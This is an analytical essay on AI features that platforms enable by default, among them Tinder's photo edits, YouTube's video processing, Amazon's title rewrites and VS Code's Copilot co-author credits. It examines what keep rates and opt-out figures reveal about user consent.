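If 90% of users keep an AI edit to their photos, the company can fairly say that they accept it only if everyone notices the edit and every objector removes it. If only half of users notice the edit and only half of those who object remove it, then out of every 100 users, 20 notice and object, but ten of them still show a photo they dislike. Another 20 would dislike theirs if they knew about the edit. These 30 people are a third of the 90 who kept it. In the most extreme example, the keep rate is still 90% even though four in five users would reject the edit.

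A 90% keep rate therefore means that at least 10% of users objected, assuming nobody reversed an edit by mistake. The true share could be anywhere above that.

With Tinder, the biggest uncertainty is how many people noticed the edit, even with the notification. Someone who saw it and hated it could remove it in a few taps, so most of these people probably did. But Rubin's edited photo could have been on her profile, unreversed, for up to a month before she logged in. Whether Tinder counted her as having kept it depends on when it measured and whether it left out inactive users. Someone who deleted their whole profile in disgust might not have reversed the edit either.

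The figure for inaccurate photos is even harder to interpret. According to Tinder's help page, people who disable an edit can then give feedback on the tool. If Tinder collected its reports of inaccuracy this way, nobody who kept an edited photo, including people who never saw the edit, could have contributed to the 0.5%. If exactly 10% of users reversed an edit and 0.5% flagged one, only one in twenty of those who reversed an edit would have flagged a problem, and we could not learn from the figure why the other nineteen wanted their original back.

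"Inaccurate" also covers only one kind of complaint. Marta might agree that a sharpened photo looks like her mother and still prefer the softer original. Even a small percentage can be a lot of people. If Tinder had edited a million photos, 0.5% would mean 5,000 people who thought their profile photo was inaccurate.

Other evidence about what daters want is mixed. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of about 1,000 dating-app users, nearly half said AI made no difference to them when they wrote a profile or talked to matches (Fortune, 2025). Members of Gen Z were more uncomfortable than others with using AI to modify pictures, and more than half of Tinder's users are under 30. But people may dislike the idea of AI photos and still like a particular picture of themselves. Some daters seek out AI help. CBS News' *In the cutthroat world of online dating, men use AI* quotes one man who said the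 changes to his AI-enhanced photos were "very subtle". Some of Tinder's 90% were probably pleased with the results.

In the photo-editing study by Amin and colleagues, participants had to accept or dismiss the AI's proposals themselves, and they accepted about 44% of the ones they decided on. The AI editor offered creative changes as well as technical fixes, so we can't treat the gap between 44% and 90% as a measure of inertia. But the result suggests that people who have to look at each edit can be much choosier than a keep rate implies.

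### The Firefox switch that few people used

Mozilla hurried to finish Firefox's AI Controls after a backlash against its plans for AI in the browser. Its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, wrote that he too was getting annoyed at seeing AI everywhere. But after Mozilla released the controls, "almost nobody used it", he recalled in August 2026. In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features, so at most about 4% used the controls to turn anything off.

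Enzor-DeMeo wrote that it would be "another mistake" to conclude that people love AI, and pointed to surveys showing how little they trust the companies that make it. He also thinks people disagree about what AI is. Firefox's translation tool relies on machine learning, and most people found it useful, but users were more likely to turn off features closer to generative AI, which creates new content.

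That pattern suggests that at least some people who used the controls made a considered choice. Inertia can explain why someone leaves every feature on, but not why someone turns off one feature and keeps another. The pattern provides much less information about the roughly 96% who turned nothing off.

Enzor-DeMeo's main conclusion is that users care most about being able to opt out. This is plausible, because people can value an option they never use. Shoppers may prefer a store that gives refunds even if they keep everything they buy. But the low use of the switch doesn't establish this, because Mozilla could have seen the same 1% if most users had never heard of the controls or didn't care about them. A better test would be to tell a random group of users about the switch and see whether they came to trust Firefox more than users who weren't told.

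The Firefox figures are also a poor guide to AI edits. They mostly concern tools for using the web, such as page translation, which changes how one reader sees somebody else's writing but doesn't change anything the reader has made. Enzor-DeMeo describes the browser's AI features as optional, and someone who dislikes an optional tool can ignore it and has little reason to look for a switch to turn it off. A Tinder user who disliked an edited photo, however, had to act to remove it.

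### Opt-outs on 3.4 million websites

The clearest recent figures on AI defaults come from a case where the default protects people's work. Website owners can tell AI companies not to train on their pages, usually by adding a line to robots.txt, a file of instructions for the programs that collect web pages. Many owners never write this file themselves because the company that hosts their site or runs their online shop writes it for them.

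Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026 to find out who had set these opt-outs. He matched each site's file against the templates that companies use, and compared companies that opt their customers out by default with those that leave it to the customer:

| Company | How the opt-out works | Share of the company's sites that have it |
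|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a platform for online shops | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% of its Polish shops |
| Shoptet, a platform for online shops | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% of Czech, 62.4% of Slovak and 67.0% of Hungarian shops |
| Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites | Off unless the customer turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off unless the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

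These figures are unlikely to reflect what owners wanted, because that would mean IdoSell's merchants object to AI training at least 45 times as often as Cloudflare's customers. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users.

About 3.8% of the Czech sites opted out of AI training, compared with 0.7% of the German ones. Without the template from Shoptet, a shop platform, the Czech figure would have been about 0.8%. Most of the gap therefore reflects one company's decision, though it could be mistaken for stronger public opposition in the Czech Republic.

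Even so, the comparison doesn't show how much effect the defaults had, because nobody assigned owners to companies at random. IdoSell and Shoptet serve online shops, while Cloudflare and Squarespace have a wider range of customers, who may feel differently about AI. The settings also differ in how easy they are to find and what else they block. Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers within its network. Such blocks don't appear in the files Lawenda collected, so some owners who seem to have done nothing may have refused.

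Lawenda's method probably also exaggerates the difference. He recognised the shop platforms by their robots.txt files, which also contain the opt-out. A merchant who had replaced the whole file would no longer count as a customer of the platform, so the platform's figures leave out some of the people who had rejected the default. His statistical models account for most of the difference between Czech and German sites once they include each site's platform, but he says they measure associations and do not identify causes.

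Shoptet's default was also only weeks old when Lawenda collected his data. He checked archived copies of 25 of its shops and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between August and mid-September 2026. Merchants had had little time to find the setting and decide whether they agreed with it. About 1% of Shoptet's shops had a line permitting all uses, which suggests a deliberate choice. Most of the others without the opt-out had no such line, perhaps because their owners had cleared the setting or because the new default had not reached them.

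Many people who object to Tinder's default would probably like IdoSell's, because it protects merchants who haven't thought about AI training. As with default encryption, they can consistently support IdoSell's default and oppose Tinder's. But they can't consistently cite IdoSell's 95% as proof that merchants reject AI training and dismiss Tinder's 90% as inertia.

### Few sign-ups do not mean rejection

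The same caution applies to settings that are off by default. Hardly any Squarespace owners had turned on the training opt-out, but we can't conclude that nearly all of them are happy for AI companies to use their pages. Some may not know about the setting, and others may expect AI companies to ignore it. Lawenda also suggests that owners of small sites may leave it off because they want to stay visible in AI search.

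Popular websites opted out at 3.6 to 13 times the rate of other sites, depending on the country. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. Large sites are more likely to have staff who know about robots.txt, so some owners of small sites might opt out too if they had the same help. But popular sites may also have more to lose, since their content is worth more to AI companies. Lawenda's data can't separate the two explanations.

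The arithmetic for sign-ups is almost the same as for reversals. A user turns a feature on only if they know about it, want it and get round to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of users have heard of a photo-sharpening tool, half of them want it and half of those turn it on. Only 5% of users end up with the tool, though half might want it if they knew about it. The figure would also be 5% if everyone had heard of the tool, only 5% wanted it and all of them turned it on. A team therefore shouldn't abandon a feature, or turn it on for everyone, just because few people signed up.

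Companies don't always treat low figures as rejection. In its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Tinder's parent company, Match Group, called it "promising" that about 10% of users with access to a new search tool, which it was testing in Canada, had submitted a search. Tinder's figures for Photo Enhance would fit about 10% of users having reversed an edit. If that many did, the company treated a similar level of activity as a sign that people were satisfied. Both interpretations could be right, because trying a search is different from undoing an edit, but in each case the company chose the one that favoured its product.

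Repeated use is better evidence of agreement than a single click. When Tinder tested a tab for local events in Los Angeles, 71% of eligible users aged 18 to 24 engaged with it, and more than half of the users who visited it came back the following week. Those who came back already knew what the tab contained. For a photo tool, the closest equivalent would be a user who sees one edited picture and then chooses to have another edited.

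### Telling agreement from inertia

A company can learn much more by setting each user's default at random. Suppose 90% of the users who start with a feature on keep it, and 8% of those who start with it off turn it on. Then about 8% of users want the feature enough to choose it under either default, and 10% dislike it enough to refuse it. The other 82% keep whichever setting they start with.

In the Sacramento electricity trial, the passive group made up around 70% of customers. If the utility had enrolled everyone automatically, it could easily have missed this, because it would have seen only that about 90% stayed, which is similar to Tinder's keep rate.

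A randomised default identifies how many users are passive, but not what they would want if they thought about it. The company can find out more by giving a third random group a prompted choice. Let *K* be the share who keep the feature when it starts on, *U* the share who turn it on when it starts off, and *Y* the share who say yes when asked. The share of passive users who would say yes is then:

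(*Y* − *U*) / (*K* − *U*)

With *K* at 90%, *U* at 8% and *Y* at 49%, half of the passive users want the feature. If *Y* were 80%, nearly nine in ten of them would. The formula assumes that a default never pushes people to choose the opposite, and that users who would make the same choice under either default also make it when asked. The result also depends on people answering the prompt carefully. Many people in the cookie-banner experiments agreed without reading, and careless "yes" answers would make the formula overstate how many passive users want the feature.

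Randomly turning on an edit can harm people who haven't agreed to it, so a company should either recruit volunteers or show the edited photos only in private. Researchers can sometimes learn from changes that companies have already made, and Lawenda suggests treating new platform defaults as natural experiments. For example, he could return to Shoptet's shops in a year and count how many had removed the opt-out. If Shoptet also told a random half of its merchants about the setting, comparing the two halves would show how many merchants kept it only because they didn't know about it.

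A quicker check is to count reversals only among users who saw both versions. Tinder's slider let users compare the two, and the company may already have records of who used it. If 12% of those users went back to their original, the 90% keep rate would be fairly close to a measure of agreement, but not if half of them did. Because people who open a comparison may be more suspicious than average, a fairer test would show both versions to a random sample of users the next time they logged in.

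The company should also survey people who kept the edit, after telling them that AI changed their photo. It could first ask whether they already knew, then show them the two versions unlabeled and ask which one they want on their profile. Lawenda proposes similar surveys to find out whether website owners know about the setting that opts them out. The company shouldn't count users who don't reply as satisfied, since they are probably the least likely to have noticed the edit.

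The survey should include a separate question about whether the company should have asked permission first. A user who prefers the edited picture would probably keep it, but may still object to finding it on a live profile.

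## Photos, videos and product listings changed by default

Like Tinder, YouTube changed users' work first and heard their objections afterwards. In 2025 it sharpened some creators' short videos without telling them. Amazon publishes AI changes to listings if sellers have not objected within 14 days. X, TikTok and Meta left the original posts alone but let other people make AI versions of them. These disputes give some idea of how much harm a default can do and how much of it people can undo, but they are a poor guide to how often defaults cause harm, because they became known only after people complained.

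### YouTube's sharpened Shorts

Some viewers suspected as early as June 2025 that YouTube was altering Shorts. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* describes a June 27 Reddit post in which a user compared screenshots of one video at different resolutions and argued that AI had added and removed details. Rick Beato, who runs a music channel, noticed that a clip of his interview with Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready looked filtered, according to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* (2025).

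Rhett Shull, a musician with about 750,000 subscribers, made a more careful comparison in a video published on August 15, using a clip he had posted to both YouTube and Instagram. Windows Central's *It just looks wrong* quotes him pointing out his guitar strings, the logo and wrinkles on his shirt, and his hair. He also saw "an oil painting effect" on his face in the YouTube version. Instagram compresses videos too, so a difference between the two versions proved little by itself, but YouTube soon confirmed that it was processing some Shorts.

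YouTube altered creators' videos by default. Android Authority reported that YouTube had not asked for their consent and, at that stage, gave them no way to turn the processing off. Shull worried most about his audience's trust. He said that he would have taken an altered Short from the entertainers Rhett & Link for an AI-generated video if he had come across it while scrolling.

YouTube defended the processing on August 20, when Rene Ritchie, who handles its relations with creators, wrote "No GenAI, no upscaling" and described an experiment on selected Shorts that used "traditional machine learning technology" to reduce blur and noise. Machine learning, a broader category than generative AI, covers any method by which software learns patterns from examples. Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025) quotes Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation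 at the University of Pittsburgh, as saying that YouTube chose the term to obscure its use of AI, since machine learning is a branch of AI. A writer for The Atlantic, in an article excerpted by the AI Incident Database, wrote that "generative AI" has no strict technical definition.

Even if YouTube used the terms correctly, creators could learn little from them about what would happen to their videos. Software that removes blur has to estimate detail the camera did not capture, whatever its designers call it. Shull complained that viewers would think they were looking at AI, and a technical label can't prevent that because viewers never see it.

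Ritchie also compared the processing to what a modern smartphone does during recording. But a phone improves a picture before its owner sees it, as TechRadar pointed out, whereas YouTube changed these videos after their creators had approved them. If Marta's phone makes the sea too blue, she can retake the photo or not post it. Woolley added that people can choose which phone features to turn on.

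On August 26 Ritchie promised an opt-out, and YouTube introduced one within months. *How to disable AI “improvements” in YouTube videos*, a post on the Brazilian technology blog Manual do Usuário, presents it as the official version of what had earlier looked like a test. YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* describes two boxes that creators can untick, one for pictures and one for sound. The box for pictures covers brightness, colour, clarity and sharpness, which sounds much like the processing Shull saw. But the page does not mention Shorts, and at least one person in a forum thread, *Youtube now modifies creator videos with AI*, believed the opt-out did not cover them.

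Creators can untick the boxes only on a computer, which is awkward for anyone who films and posts from a phone. The choice applies only to future uploads, so Shull could not use it to restore his earlier clips. Viewers can normally turn some enhancements on or off for themselves, including one that makes dialogue easier to hear, but YouTube warns that they may lose these options if a creator disables enhancements for the channel.

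### Amazon's rewritten titles

Amazon treated silence as approval well before its 2026 title rule. When it introduced stricter title rules in January 2025, it gave brand owners 14 days to act on its suggested replacements before it changed the titles itself. Seller_hBE1qZpAB3GIB parodies that process in *Why can't Amazon clearly explain the new title rules?*, in which the company proposes "terrible" titles and allows "12.6 seconds to review every single listing".

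In *Amazon's AI Changing the Title and Led to Return Spikes*, Seller_wI3jJJRzzyv8T reported that a wrong title had caused a spike in returns and asked how to stop the AI from changing listings. An Amazon employee confirmed that the review programme "does not offer the option to opt in or out", so sellers could refuse changes only one at a time. Another employee had earlier thanked a seller who said an opt-out existed, and later corrected that reply. Amazon's staff may have been unsure of the rules, and many sellers probably were too.

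The title change that began on July 27, 2026 requires sellers to keep titles within 75 characters, but brand owners can accept, edit or replace the shorter title that Amazon's AI proposes. Amazon says it set the limit because short titles fit on a phone screen and other online stores use a similar length. Sellers can put further details in a new 125-character field called Item Highlights.

Amazon (2026) gave the example of an insulated water bottle in a question-and-answer thread for sellers. Details about how long the bottle keeps drinks cold or hot moved from the title to Item Highlights. But the highlights also include the phrase "Ideal for gym, office, and outdoor adventures", a claim that was not in the old title. It may have come from elsewhere in the listing. If it didn't, a seller who missed the proposal would be advertising the bottle with a claim that Amazon wrote.

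Only brand owners get the 14 days. Other sellers can find an AI change in the listing's history after Amazon has made it. According to eCommerce Fastlane's *Amazon's AI Now Rewrites Your Product Titles* (2026), sellers outside Brand Registry, Amazon's programme for brand owners, get no review at all. The article gives the hypothetical example of a "Replacement Battery Compatible with Dyson V11 Vacuum Cleaners". If the AI removed the words "compatible with", the listing might seem to offer a genuine Dyson part. Small sellers who can't review the title would be the most exposed to such a mistake.

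If Amazon proposed new titles for 5,000 of a large seller's listings at once, the seller would have to check about 357 a day to finish in 14 days. Amazon is instead spreading the changes over the rest of 2026, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon’s New Product Title Policy Also Applies to Its Own Listings* (2026). That reduces the daily work, but someone has to keep checking the dashboard for months.

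Sellers can edit a title at any time, including after Amazon has rewritten it. This is much better than having to write to customer support, and a seller with many listings can upload corrections in a spreadsheet. But they can't restore a title longer than 75 characters, because that would break the rule. They also can't recover the sales they lost or the returns they paid for while a wrong title was live.

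Amazon made few concessions. It postponed the start date to August 3 and answered sellers' questions, EcommerceBytes reported, and a moderator promised that Amazon would not change titles that already met the rules. Amazon also announced that sellers had updated more than 984 million titles since June. Those updates may reflect the threat of AI rewriting more than support for the limit. One seller planned to shorten every title by hand and advised others to do the same "before the AI does it for you". Similarly, employees in the prescription programme that Beshears and colleagues studied responded when they stood to lose their subsidy.

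According to PPC Land, Amazon says sellers accepted more than 90% of recommendations from its AI listing tools in 2025, when those tools generated over 12 million listings. This is weak evidence that sellers approve of rewrites they never requested, because sellers who use AI to create a listing want its help.

### Pictures and videos that other users could change

In December 2025, X let any user edit any public image with Grok, its AI, and post the result as a reply. The original poster could not refuse and received no notification, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. Another button turned still pictures into six-second videos with sound. The artist Jeff Treves thought he had found an opt-out in X's privacy settings, but it covered only AI training. Some artists deleted old pictures or reposted them as GIFs to make them harder to edit.

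Elon Musk, who owns X, responded by promoting the feature. Some people who replied to him were enjoying it, while others asked for an opt-out. The feature makes it easier to alter a public picture and automatically puts the altered copy under the original, where the artist's own followers will see it, though X could fairly have argued that anyone could already download the picture and edit it elsewhere. SAN reported that Grok had come under scrutiny in India for generating sexual images of women and children without their consent, but did not say whether people had used the edit button to make them.

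In April 2026, TikTok was testing a much more limited tool, Meme Remixer, which made AI images from single frames of other people's videos. According to ContentGrip's *TikTok pulls AI remix setting after creator backlash*, a setting called "Allow AI to remix content" was on by default across users' accounts, including those of people outside the test. Users had to turn it off separately for each video.

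TikTok said that the tool could not alter whole videos and that it did not use people's content from the tool to train generative AI. It then paused the test and removed the setting. OECD's *TikTok's AI Meme Remixer Sparks Privacy and Consent Backlash*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the feature as a "hazard", meaning that it could plausibly have led to harm but nobody had reported any. TikTok had been more careful with a separate feature that makes AI versions of people. Users had to record themselves to confirm their identity before anyone could use their likeness, and they could control who used it.

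Meta launched Muse Image on Tuesday, July 7, 2026, with permission to use public Instagram accounts switched on by default. People could generate AI pictures based on an account just by tagging it in a prompt. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Reuters) that the actor Hannah Einbinder urged Instagram users to turn the permission off, and that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did the same on Thursday. Meta withdrew account tagging on Friday. It said it had meant to offer a creative tool and give people control over the use of their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark". The union welcomed the decision.

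Besides public anger, the prospect of government scrutiny in India may have been a reason. Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, told SAN that Meta has a large presence in the country, where the government reportedly planned to check whether the tool complied with its deepfake rules.

An opt-in rule for account holders would also have given no say to people who appear in someone else's photos. The social media specialist Sarah Whittle asked what would happen to children's faces and to others who had never agreed to be in a public post. Under such a rule, Marta could consent to AI versions of her beach photos without the agreement of strangers who appear in them.

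### Settings that remained on

Meta's withdrawal was narrower than many people thought. Fulks said that users could no longer tag an account, but the setting that let others "remix" their content was still on unless they opted out. CMS described the tool as paused later that month, so the setting may have been short-lived.

YouTube introduced a similar default within weeks after TikTok backed down. Its Reimagine tool lets viewers take a frame from someone else's Short and generate a new eight-second video, adding objects or themselves. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in early May that the tool was on by default and that creators could turn it off only on a computer. They could change the setting for existing Shorts in bulk, but had to change it by hand for every new upload.

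To refuse Reimagine, creators had to choose "allow only audio remixing". That apparently blocks other visual remixes too, so a creator who enjoys fans' own edits can't refuse only the AI ones. Google defends the default by arguing that each AI clip links back to the original Short and could bring its creator new viewers. This could help a comedian trying to build an audience, but an artist may not want their name linked to strange AI videos.

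### How the designs compare

The table sets these features side by side as they worked when people objected to them, with later changes where they matter.

| Feature | Notice | How people could refuse | Older content | Undoing a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's processing of Shorts | None until people complained | Not possible during the experiment | Later opt-out covers only new uploads | No way to restore a clip reported |
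| Amazon's AI titles | General announcement in June, then 14 days for brand owners; other sellers can check afterwards | One listing at a time, or by shortening the title first | Included | Edit at any time, up to 75 characters |
| X's image editing | None, even after an edit | Not possible | Included if public | Original unchanged, but edited copies posted as replies |
| TikTok's remix setting | A setting appeared without a clear explanation | One video at a time | Each video had its own switch | TikTok paused the test |
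| Meta's Muse Image tagging | None when someone made a picture | A setting on the account | Included if public | Pictures already made stayed available |
| YouTube's Reimagine | Opt-out not widely advertised | On a computer, with no switch for all future uploads | Creators can change existing Shorts together | Original unchanged, and AI clips link to it |

Amazon gave more notice than any other company in the table, and it is the only one that shows some people the exact change before publishing it. A brand owner who checks the dashboard can stop a bad title before it does any harm. X's users could prevent harm from edits to their pictures only by deleting the pictures or making their posts private.

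Refusing item by item suits Amazon better than it suited TikTok. A seller has to read each new title to know whether it is accurate, so it makes sense to decide on each one separately. TikTok's users were deciding whether strangers could use AI on their videos at all, and most people would probably give the same answer for every video. A user with 800 videos who spent ten seconds on each would need more than two hours to refuse for all of them. A switch for the whole account, with exceptions for particular videos, would have suited TikTok's users better.

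Companies applied most of these features to work that was already online, but YouTube's opt-out from enhancements covers only new uploads. A platform that has kept the original can restore it after its own edit, but it can't easily recall every copy of a picture that a stranger has made. The case for asking first is therefore stronger when strangers can alter someone's work than when the company makes a small edit itself. A small edit can still be expensive, as the seller with the returns found, but the company knows which listings it changed.

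There is little evidence of actual harm in most of these cases. The seller who reported a spike in returns gave no figures. According to PPC Land, another seller said traffic to updated titles fell for two weeks, but attributed this to a temporary delay in search indexing and saw early signs of recovery. Shull described a loss of trust but didn't measure it, and the TikTok test ended before anyone had reported harm. The harm was not necessarily small, since buyers who skip a badly titled listing don't usually tell the seller why.

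### What people objected to

The Shorts experiment doesn't show whether people objected to the default, the lack of notice or the result, and companies could draw different lessons from each. The experiment was on by default, YouTube hadn't announced it, and faces looked wrong. TechRadar thought creators were more upset about the secrecy than about the tools, but creators noticed the changes because the videos looked odd. If the sharpening had been good enough, Beato would have had no reason to complain, even though YouTube still wouldn't have asked his permission.

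Objections to TikTok's and Meta's features had less to do with quality. Many TikTok users who complained had never seen an AI image made from their videos, because they were not in the test. Within two days of the launch, Meta's critics were telling people to opt out. They objected mainly to giving strangers permission by default. Because a convincing fake does more damage than a clumsy one, better pictures would probably have worried some of them more.

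Amazon announced the change nearly seven weeks ahead, and many sellers were still furious, which suggests that notice alone doesn't satisfy people. Some of their anger was about the limit on title length. A seller of industrial parts needed room for sizes and materials, an art dealer said some artists' names alone took up over 50 characters, and a toy seller wanted space for the edition, set and rarity. They would have had the same complaints if people had written all the new titles.

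Other sellers objected to what the AI wrote. One who checked its suggestions for some important listings called them "completely devoid of product knowledge". Another, who often used AI to write listings, found the first few changes "not bad" and applied them, but stopped when the tool began producing errors and a bullet point that Amazon's own system flagged as breaking the rules. For sellers like this one, the quality of the changes probably matters more than the default.

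After the Shorts experiment, YouTube announced Super resolution, which uses AI to sharpen low-resolution videos, in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens*. Like the Shorts processing, it is on by default. But YouTube fixed much of what had gone wrong with Shorts by announcing the feature, offering an opt-out and promising to keep the original files. Viewers can also see a label in the settings and switch back to the original resolution.

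YouTube promised creators "complete control over their library", but the opt-out on its help page doesn't affect videos already uploaded. A writer for the technology magazine Stuff still thought the feature should be opt-in, because YouTube's AI would otherwise alter videos without express consent, and he found imperfections "more charming and authentic". His view suggests that some people will object to the default even when notice and restoration are good. We can't tell from one writer how common that view is, and nobody has compared complaints about the two features while accounting for differences in quality.

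A complaint about Reddit suggests that asking for approval before using AI-generated images doesn't prevent all objections. Creative Bloq reported that an independent game developer uploaded screenshots for an advertisement and found that Reddit had generated fake ones from them. As far as the developer could tell, Reddit would not use the fakes unless the advertiser selected them. The developer still objected that Reddit had put the artwork into an AI system without clear consent, and worried about accidentally adding the fakes to the advertisement. Reddit could have prevented both problems by asking before it generated anything.

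### Default changes that people accepted quietly

Features that nobody minds rarely make the news, so these cases can't show how often people object to AI defaults. Suppose companies turn on 200 features in a year, users object strongly to ten, and journalists write about only those ten. Every feature in the news would have drawn strong objections, though users objected to only 5% of all the features. Readers would get the same impression if users had objected to 150 of the 200.

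The people quoted in each case aren't typical either. Shull could publish his complaint to hundreds of thousands of subscribers, and one critical comment on his video had 11,000 likes. Few creators have an audience that large, and even fewer would post the same clip on two sites and compare the guitar strings. Amazon's two main forum threads about titles had 190 and 410 replies, very few for a change involving hundreds of millions of listings. But sellers who didn't reply may not have been content, for the same reasons that Tinder's keep rate is hard to interpret.

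Ordinary video compression is the clearest example of a default change that people have accepted. Tubefilter called compression normal in the same article that criticised the sharpening. Shull and Beato make videos for a living and almost certainly know that YouTube compresses them, but they complained only when the company began changing how people looked. This is better evidence of acceptance than silence from users who may never have heard of compression. However, it comes from only a few professionals, and compression need not involve AI.

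YouTube's Stable volume, which reduces the difference between the quiet and loud parts of a video, is a less clear example. Some creators may welcome it, but a musician might have made a part quiet on purpose. Viewers can turn it off, but most have no original to compare it with, so they may not realise YouTube has changed anything.

Researchers could get a fairer sample by starting with a list of features instead of a list of complaints. They could go through several companies' update logs, pick out every feature that changes or adds to users' work by default, and then look for complaints about each one. Most of the AI features in YouTube's log of updates for creators, such as suggested replies to comments, don't change published work until the creator acts, though the automatic location tags in Shorts are an exception. The logs would still miss changes that companies never announced. For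 example, YouTube's log has no entry for its processing of Shorts.

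## Credits and labels that AI features add to a user's work

In April 2026 Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), began naming the company's AI assistant, Copilot, as a co-author of code that users saved. As with YouTube's processing of Shorts, Microsoft's update notes didn't mention the change when it first reached users.

Permission is more complicated for credits than for most edits. Hardly anyone but Marta cares whether an app sharpens her beach photos, but employers, readers and other programmers may want to know that AI helped with a piece of work, even if its author would rather not tell them. That gives companies a reason to add a true statement without asking. VS Code added both true and false statements, and this reason supports only the true ones.

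### How Copilot became a co-author

Most programmers keep the history of a project in a program called Git. Each entry, known as a commit, records a set of changes, who made them and a short message describing them. If two people worked on the changes, the author can end the message with a line that begins "Co-authored-by:" and gives the other person's name and email address. Websites that host code, such as GitHub, then show both as authors.

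A wrong line in a commit message is easy to fix at first but becomes awkward to fix later. Git calculates each commit's identifier partly from its message and the previous commit's identifier, so correcting one message changes the identifiers of that commit and every later one. Colleagues who have already copied the history then have to replace their copies.

VS Code added the credit for AI in version 1.110, released on March 4, 2026, according to Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, mentioned it in the last item of a list of updates. The setting was off by default, so programmers who wanted the credit had to turn it on. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* recounts that in April a Microsoft product manager, Courtney Webster, proposed changing the default to "all", and that Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code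 team approved the change on April 16. The change reached ordinary users on April 22, with version 1.117, though some news reports date it to April 16.

The "all" setting credited Copilot for any help, including the short suggestions that appear while someone types. A week later, version 1.118 limited the credit to changes that Copilot made through chat or as an agent, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Version 1.119 turned the credit off again.

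| Version | Release date in 2026 | Default | What the release notes told users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.117 | April 22 | On for any AI help | Nothing about the credit |
| 1.118 | April 29 | On for chat and agents | A short entry, outside the highlights |
| 1.119 | May 6 | Off | Nothing about the credit |

Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.117* (2026) did not announce the default, even though users got its widest version in that release. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026) announced the credit and named the setting that controls it. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) did not mention that the default had returned to "off", so a programmer who had found Copilot in their history could not learn of the change from the notes.

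A bug also made VS Code credit Copilot with work it had not done, even for people who had switched off the editor's AI features. VS Code added the credit line after the user had finished the commit message, so users could not see it in the message box and delete it. It's FOSS describes a developer who replaced a message drafted by Copilot with their own and still found Copilot credited in the commit history.

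Users took a while to work out what was happening. In *VS Code v1.117.0 automatically adds GitHub Copilot as your co author*, a thread on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, adithyassekhar first complained of getting the line without using Copilot at all, then after some testing traced it to a typo correction they had accepted by pressing Tab. Another commenter found that the line did not appear when the suggestions were off or unused, but people who had disabled AI altogether reported getting it. The bug evidently didn't affect everyone, and there is no public count of the commits with a false credit. An early report, heise online's *WTF*, said the credit applied only where a programmer had used Copilot, which is how the feature should have worked.

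Vasyura apologised on Hacker News for turning the feature on "without sufficient upfront validation". Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that he denied any ill intent and gave two reasons for the change: some customers expected VS Code to identify AI-generated code, and many similar tools already did so. Windows Central took one of his comments to mean that testers had caught the bug before release, but Microsoft said on GitHub that testing had missed it.

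In that account, Microsoft also promised to get users' consent before adding the line, whatever the default. This goes further than switching the setting off, because a company can switch a setting back on in a later update. Microsoft could easily keep the promise by asking users to choose the first time Copilot makes a substantial change. If Microsoft always asks first, the default will matter much less than it did in April.

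### False credits and unrequested credits

Many developers complained both that the credit was false and that nobody had asked them, and these complaints need different remedies. Suppose a programmer turns the credit on because she wants to be open about using AI, then writes a commit entirely by herself. If VS Code still credits Copilot, her consent doesn't justify the credit, because she agreed to an accurate record. Her colleague, who let Copilot write half of his commit, may find an accurate credit in his history and still object that Microsoft added it without asking.

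One user quoted by Windows Central feared that a false credit would make them look as if they had used an AI tool their employer had not approved, and said this "could cost people their jobs". An employer who searched the history for Copilot's name would find the credit, and the programmer would have only their own word that they had not used Copilot. The fear is reasonable, though no report names anyone who lost a job this way.

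Others worried about ownership. The Hacker News user lightdot asked whether Microsoft had consulted its lawyers, and whether it was claiming copyright in code that an AI assistant had touched. Lee (2026) writes in *Vibe Coding Authorship* that copyright protection is shrinking for code that people produce by describing what they want to an AI, because the US Copyright Office takes a restrictive view of human authorship. Calling Copilot a co-author doesn't by itself give Microsoft any rights, but a programmer suing someone for copying might have to explain why the project's history lists an AI as an author.

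Credit normally comes with responsibility, which is another reason the word "co-author" annoyed people. One commenter in adithyassekhar's thread joked that if Copilot gets co-author credit for suggesting a comma, it should also take responsibility for its bugs and answer the emergency call at 2 a.m. A human co-author can explain a decision to a reviewer months later, but when the credited co-author is an AI, the named human has to answer all the questions.

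Commits with trivial AI help are the hardest to classify. A user in the same thread got the co-author line after autocomplete changed one variable name, and pointed out that by this standard every program that tidies up code should also be a co-author. VS Code added the line by design, not because of the bug, since the setting was "all" and Copilot had done something. But the line still misled readers, because anyone reading the history would take "co-authored" to mean a real contribution.

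Version 1.118 narrowed the credit to chat and agents, which removes most of these absurd cases. But an agent that renamed a file still gets the same line as one that wrote the whole program. A reviewer would learn far more from a line such as "Copilot wrote the tests", and the author would be best placed to write it.

According to Windows Central, Vasyura said the team had reversed the change because of the bug, not the backlash. Some developers didn't believe him. Even if he was right, the bug explained only the false credits. Webster proposed the new default and Vasyura approved it on purpose, so if Microsoft had only fixed the bug, it would still have added accurate credits to people's work without asking. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reported that, even after the reversal, developers were unhappy that the bug had reached a public release.

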